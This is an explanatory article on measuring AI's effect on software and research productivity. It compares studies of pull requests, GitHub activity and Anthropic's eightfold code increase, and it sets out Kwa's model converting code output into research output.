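If review and revision grew to 350 hours, the project would take as much effort as before, even though the developers wrote the code twice as fast. A log kept only by the people who wrote the code would still show a ratio of 2.

At the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found that the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly with automation. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Reversed changes did not become more common, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss code that works and is hard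 to maintain. If the earlier level of human review was worthwhile, part of the company's gain came from skipping useful review.

An independent study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), also finds that the gains shrink between writing code and finishing software. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

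| Measure | Relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone could quote any of these as the productivity gain. Releases come closest to measuring finished work, but they may understate the gain, since a team that publishes a new version every month might put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps had not increased.

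The increase in code is far larger than the 30% that Chen and Stratton found. One reason is that Demirer and colleagues measured individuals who took up the tools, mostly through their public projects, while Chen and Stratton measured whole firms. Developers may also adopt a new agent just as they start an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing them with developers who had been equally active beforehand, but developers with similar past activity may still differ in what they are about to start.

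### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

The eightfold increase in merged code mentioned in the first section comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It is a before-and-after comparison within one company. Code per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the rise. But Anthropic's staff and products changed greatly over the same years, and the report calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also says that human review has become a bottleneck.

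The analysis in which Kwa converts this figure into research output dates from July 2026. His basic formula is:

U = M^β

*M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in what each researcher produces overall. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is 2.83. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, which assumes researchers still spend half their time coding.

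That assumption may be wrong, so Kwa repeated the calculation for different elasticities of substitution between code and other work.

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the basic formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

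The result barely changes because the amount of code is already known. If researchers now spend less time coding, AI must have sped up their coding more for them to produce eight times as much code, and they have more time for everything else. If they spend more time coding, the speed-up must have been smaller. The two effects nearly cancel when *M* is close to 7.4, which Kwa acknowledges is partly a coincidence. They cancel less well at other values, but at *M* = 4.4, Kwa's figure after correcting for wordy code, the result still ranges only from about 2.0 to 2.2 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

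The check does not cover *β*, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the formula gives 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had AI.

Kwa gives three main reasons why 2.83 may be too high: AI may write wordier code, researchers may be producing code of little value, and they may spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and the newer models did not seem much wordier. His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight and thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold. The formula would then give about 1.6, assuming half the time is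 spent coding.

The estimate may also be too low. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, although Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

None of these numbers is the ratio for a fixed project. Under the assumptions of the basic formula, coding is eight times as fast and the other half of the work takes as long as before, so a researcher would finish a project she would have done anyway only 1 / (0.5 / 8 + 0.5), or 1.8, times as fast. What she now produces in a week would have taken 4.5 weeks without AI, because so much of it is code. The 2.83 is between 1.8 and 4.5, as Cunningham and Whitfill's inequality predicts for the gain in value.

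Anthropic's assessment of its research as a whole is much more modest. In April 2026 it described AI's contribution as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress, and it again reported no sustained doubling when it later released Claude Mythos 5.1. This assessment and Kwa's estimate can both be true because the pace of AI research also depends on how much computing power is available for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that estimates the gain in overall pace by raising the speed-up in researchers' work to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.83-fold gain for each researcher becomes a 1.77-fold gain in the overall pace, and doubling the pace would require each researcher to produce about 3.5 times as much.
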